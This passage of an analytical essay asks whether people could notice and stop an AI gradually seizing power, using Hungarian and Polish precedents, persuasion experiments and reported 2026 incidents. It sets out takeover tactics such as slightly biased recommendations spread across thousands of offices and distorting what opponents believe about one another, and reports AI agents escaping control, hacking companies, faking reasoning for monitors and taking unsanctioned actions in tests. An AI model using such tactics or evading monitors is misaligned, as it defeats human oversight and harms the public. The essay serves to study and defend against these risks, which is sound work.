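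Critics of the document also question who decides what Claude refuses. An essay in Lawfare objects that a political constitution limits rulers to protect the people they rule, and that Anthropic's does not set out to do this. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, notes that society usually reserves conscientious objection for people with genuine moral commitments, such as soldiers and doctors. Whether or not Claude has such commitments, Anthropic can revise the document, and the company acknowledges that some of its specialised models may not fully fit it. Military versions of AI models, where refusal could matter most, might be trained to follow quite different rules.

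If the misaligned AI were Claude, the constitution would be weak protection, because training would already have failed to produce the intended behaviour. Refusals by other developers' models would then matter more. Anthropic also asks Claude not to help other AIs, or other copies of itself, escape human control. A misaligned AI that needed help from several models would have to deceive them or find willing ones.

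AI models might not be difficult to deceive. In the hardest part of Hall's test, the request was an innocent-looking programming task, and only the surrounding code revealed its authoritarian purpose. All five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a database of citizens' social credit scores, and Opus 4.6 added logging to a system that gave worse answers to a company's critics. Opus once refused to improve code for identifying and disrupting dissidents. The constitution's absolute ban on helping to seize power covers only flagrant cases, and a gradual power grab could consist almost entirely of tasks like fixing the database bug.

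## Whether people would notice an AI's gradual power grab and agree in time

People who can still refuse to cooperate with an AI will do so only if they know something is wrong and expect others to join them. Hungarians all knew that Viktor Orbán ran the country and when the election would be. Independent polls showed how many others wanted him gone, and former insiders described how his government worked. People might have much less information if the AI in the earlier scenario, which drafts purchasing rules and briefings for a government, were slowly gaining power.

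### Finding out who is responsible

When PiS refused to seat three judges, newspapers could name the politicians who made the decision. In the AI scenario, an official signs each decision and usually has a sensible reason for it. The AI's influence shows up only as a pattern across thousands of decisions, and no official sees more than a few of them.

Suppose an AI advises 1,000 offices on contracts, and one of the two bidders for each contract would help the AI get more computing power. A fair adviser would recommend that bidder half the time, but the AI does so 55% of the time. An office with 100 contracts would expect 50 such recommendations and get about 55. Chance alone produces 55 or more about 18% of the time, so nobody there has much reason to worry. If 16 offices combined their records, they would find about 880 recommendations where they expected 800. Chance alone would produce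 a total at least that high only about once in 30,000 tries.

Comparing notes could reveal a great deal, but someone has to think of doing it, and offices that handle tax or intelligence can't easily share their files. The offices also need to know what fair advice would have looked like, which might mean asking human experts or a different AI to judge the same bids.

A tilt in an AI's behaviour could also have any of several causes. The training data might contain an unintended bias, the developer might be favouring its business partners, or a minister might have given the AI secret instructions. Opponents could agree that something was wrong and still disagree about whom to stop. If they blamed the minister, they might vote her out and leave the AI in place.

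Break-ins are plainly wrong and leave traces, so they are much easier to notice than a gradual power grab. Even so, a series of break-ins by AI agents in 2026 took months to become public. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts that the agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in May and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI told the public at the end of July, and in August it emerged that the incidents had been much worse than the first announcements implied. An AI that only made recommendations, each approved by an official, would leave investigators far less evidence.

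Outsiders also can't share observations about a model they have never used. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was using an unreleased model heavily for coding and other internal work. The public learned this only because Anthropic disclosed this information.

### An election day for AI

The American midterm elections of November 2026 brought together some separate worries about AI. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), it had become a central issue because people thought it was raising electricity bills and might take their jobs. Such complaints can mobilize voters who have never thought about misaligned AI, much as complaints about prices and hospitals mobilized Hungarians who had never thought about the Constitutional Court. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in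 new essay*, reports that calls for new restrictions on AI development are growing in Washington.

But a candidate who promises cheaper electricity can keep that promise by building power stations. No scheduled political event makes people decide whether to keep a particular AI system. Government offices decide whether to renew their contracts on different dates, mostly without public debate.

Governments could create such a date. For instance, a law could make every ministry's permission to use AI expire on the same day every two years unless parliament renewed it, much like a Canadian override of a court ruling. Before the vote, each ministry could publish what it used AI for and try to work without it for a week. That would be expensive, and a busy parliament might renew everything without looking. But the shared deadline would give officials who had each noticed something odd a reason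 to speak up at the same time.

### How well AI persuades people who are listening

An AI might also try to keep its opponents divided by arguing with them. Current models can be very persuasive under the right conditions. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

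| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group |
| --- | --- |
| AI models | About 13 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |

The debaters, four of them world champions, had strong incentives and good opportunities to prepare. They helped choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and earned more if they did well. For the coached round, they could also practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

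The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were almost completely unable to tell when a persuader was making things up.

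In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, they gave about 21 pence more after talking to an AI and 7 pence more after talking to a professional canvasser. The difference is large, but people give up a few pence more easily than a vote or a career.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had almost disappeared. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found in an earlier experiment with GPT-4o that 36–42% of the effect remained after one month. An AI that wanted to keep people persuaded for years would probably have to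 keep talking to them.

### How little it persuades people who are not

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

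Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the one open conversation moved it by 21. If the groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 1,000 people, which makes a 1-point shift hard to distinguish from zero. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument.

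The two studies are compatible, because Hackenburg's participants had agreed to a conversation and gave it their attention, whereas the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up. An AI that argues openly also lets people see what it is trying to do. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people in Britain, found that a chatbot persuaded people less when they knew it was trying to. Knowing a message's purpose may matter more than knowing that an AI wrote it, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated made no difference to how persuasive they were.

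This is fairly good news about the general public. A shift of one percentage point could still decide an election as close as Brazil's in 2022. But the experiment measured views on a single policy, and people are much less willing to change which party they support.

The evidence is less reassuring about officials. A minister who asks an AI for a briefing expects a long, dense argument and plans to read it, so she is more like Hackenburg's participants than like someone asking a chatbot for a recipe. She could miss many of the false claims in such a briefing. The AI might therefore have the most influence over the people whose approval it needs.

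Real-world evidence also suggests that AI has had little influence on the public so far. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, notes that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms. Republicans spent about 90% of that, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. When one campaign used AI chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% replied. Covert influence operations that used ChatGPT have mostly failed to find an audience, although a successful one might have gone undetected.

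In an experiment on Reddit, however, researchers from Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to argue with people on a forum for those who want their views challenged. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) reports that it changed more minds than about 98% of the forum's users, partly by inventing identities such as a trauma counsellor. Because these people had sought out opposing arguments, the result still fits the pattern that AI persuades those who are willing to listen.

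### Dividing people without changing their minds

Both main studies measured what people thought about a policy. But an AI could stop opponents from acting together by changing what they think about one another. In the example of the hundred people, 75 end up alarmed and 40 must act together. Suppose all 75 use the same AI to search for and summarise news. If it leads each of them to believe that only about 20 people share their concern, they will stay at home, even though they are no less worried.

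An AI could reshape common knowledge without arguing with anyone. It could rank a story lower, leave a complaint out of a summary or describe a movement as smaller than it is. Linch counts such attempts as a form of persuasion, but neither Hackenburg's nor Velez's team measured them. They also didn't test whether an AI could convince people that AI systems are harmless, or what would happen if every assistant a person used had the same bias for years.

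People who worry that an AI is gaining too much power can learn how many others share their concern from journalists and pollsters who don't rely on that AI. An honestly counted election also reveals the number, whatever anyone believed beforehand. News reports and polls become less useful if news organisations and pollsters come to depend on one or two models, as they might to save money.

### Alarm inside the AI companies

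Employees of AI companies are the most likely to notice a misaligned model early. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026), Mills reports, citing more than two dozen sources, that many staff at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that it might slow down or hold back.

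Some insiders have spoken publicly. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", Fortune reports. Another insider, Marks, told Fortune that more senior employees tend to be more concerned, and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and because they fear that less responsible competitors would overtake them.

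People in charge share the worry, and they can evidently act on a danger without waiting for an incident. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz reports that the aim was to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

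But Amodei also calls halting AI progress "infeasible and undesirable", and a company's lead over its rivals limits how long it can wait alone. A company three months ahead of its closest competitor could wait six weeks and keep its lead, but not six months. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A longer delay would need an agreement or a law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that OpenAI also wants to pace development, so an agreement may be easier to reach than it was.

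Alarm among AI staff would spread less easily than defection did in Hungary. Péter Magyar gave people who agreed with him a party to vote for, but the public has no clear way to act on an engineer's resignation. Hungarians could also compare what Magyar told them with conditions in their own hospitals, whereas few people can check what happened in a confidential test. Most of the sources in Mills's article are anonymous, which makes it hard for colleagues at other companies to know whom they would be joining.

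Outsiders have reasons to discount the warnings, too. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* points out that both companies have been filing to sell shares to the public. A sceptic could see the warnings as advertising for a powerful product. That explanation is less convincing for warnings from employees, since employees who own shares would probably lose money if training stopped.

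Concern has nevertheless spread somewhat. In February 2026 the subject got almost no attention in the White House or Congress, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). By the autumn AI was a central election issue, though mostly because of jobs and electricity bills.

Insiders may also fail to see a gradual power grab. Magyar had a recording of a minister to release, but a misaligned AI might not need human accomplices who could talk. The closest substitute for an insider's testimony would be the written reasoning that many models produce before they act. Mills reports that some of the most advanced internal models have hidden this reasoning or produced "cover story" versions for the people monitoring them.

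### How much time there would be

PiS governed Poland for eight years and Orbán governed Hungary for 16. Hungary's opposition lost three elections after 2010 before winning one, and it changed its approach between them. AI develops much faster. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei points out that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

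In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei forecasts "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years. Amodei runs a company that sells AI and could be too optimistic about its progress. But even if his forecast is off by several years, AI could still become far more capable in less time than Orbán spent in office.

Suppose people have a limited period in which to stop an AI before they lose the ability to refuse. If elections are held every four years and the period begins at a random point between them, a three-year period has a 75% chance of including an election, and a one-year period has a 25% chance. Even if the period includes an election, opponents may not get a second attempt. Countries vote at different times, so one of them would usually have an election soon, but an election in Denmark, for example, would do little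 about an AI in US government departments.

Fast progress in AI doesn't necessarily mean a fast power grab. An AI that gained influence through ministries and banks would have to wait for them to adopt it, and large organisations change their software slowly. It would therefore move at much the same pace as the people it needed to deceive, and elections would take place in the meantime.

A human leader who wants to move faster usually has to take bigger steps, which is how Yariv Levin alerted Israelis in January 2023. An AI might avoid this by taking many small steps at once. Orbán's parliament passed its laws one after another, but copies of an AI could make 10,000 slightly biased recommendations in 10,000 offices in the same week. The overall change would be quick, but nobody would see an unusually large step. Opponents of gradual power grabs have often benefited from having years to respond,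 and they could lose that advantage.

### Why an AI might be caught

Taking many steps at once also creates many chances to make a mistake. If each step has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being noticed, there is a 63% chance that people will notice at least one of 1,000 steps, and a more than 99% chance that they will notice at least one of 5,000. Whoever noticed one might see only an odd purchase order. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so similar orders would turn up elsewhere, and an investigator would know what to look for.

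AI tools could do much of that looking. In the example with 1,000 offices, an auditor using a different developer's model could read all 100,000 contracts much faster than a human team could. That model might share a fault with the one being audited or work with it, so human auditors would still have to check some contracts themselves. Even a small sample, judged independently, would make it harder for both models to mislead them.

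AI can also help correct false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with an AI that argued for or against it. Both kinds of argument persuaded people, but later corrections reversed the effect of the arguments for the theory. Conversations against the theory also had a large positive effect on the mock social media posts participants wrote afterwards, while conversations in favour had little effect. If real posts follow the same pattern, accurate warnings may spread better than an AI's reassurances, though conspiracy theories are a different subject from an AI's power grab.

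An AI would probably also lack the party loyalty that protected Orbán and Erdoğan for years. Few people are loyal to software that handles purchasing, so politicians could investigate it without losing votes. This would change if one party came to support AI and the other to favor restricting it, because criticism of an AI system would then sound like criticism of the party that had adopted it. Companies that profit from a system and people attached to using it would also defend it.

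Recent models have made some very visible mistakes. The UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to put malicious code into an open-source project. A source told Axios that an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had started a broader change in how AI companies think about safety. These incidents worked somewhat like small triggers because they were alarming in themselves and many people learned of them at about the same time.

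Later models may be harder to catch. Developers train against the misbehaviour they can see, which could correct a model's goals or merely teach it to avoid obvious mistakes. They will find it hard to tell which has happened, because incidents become less frequent either way.
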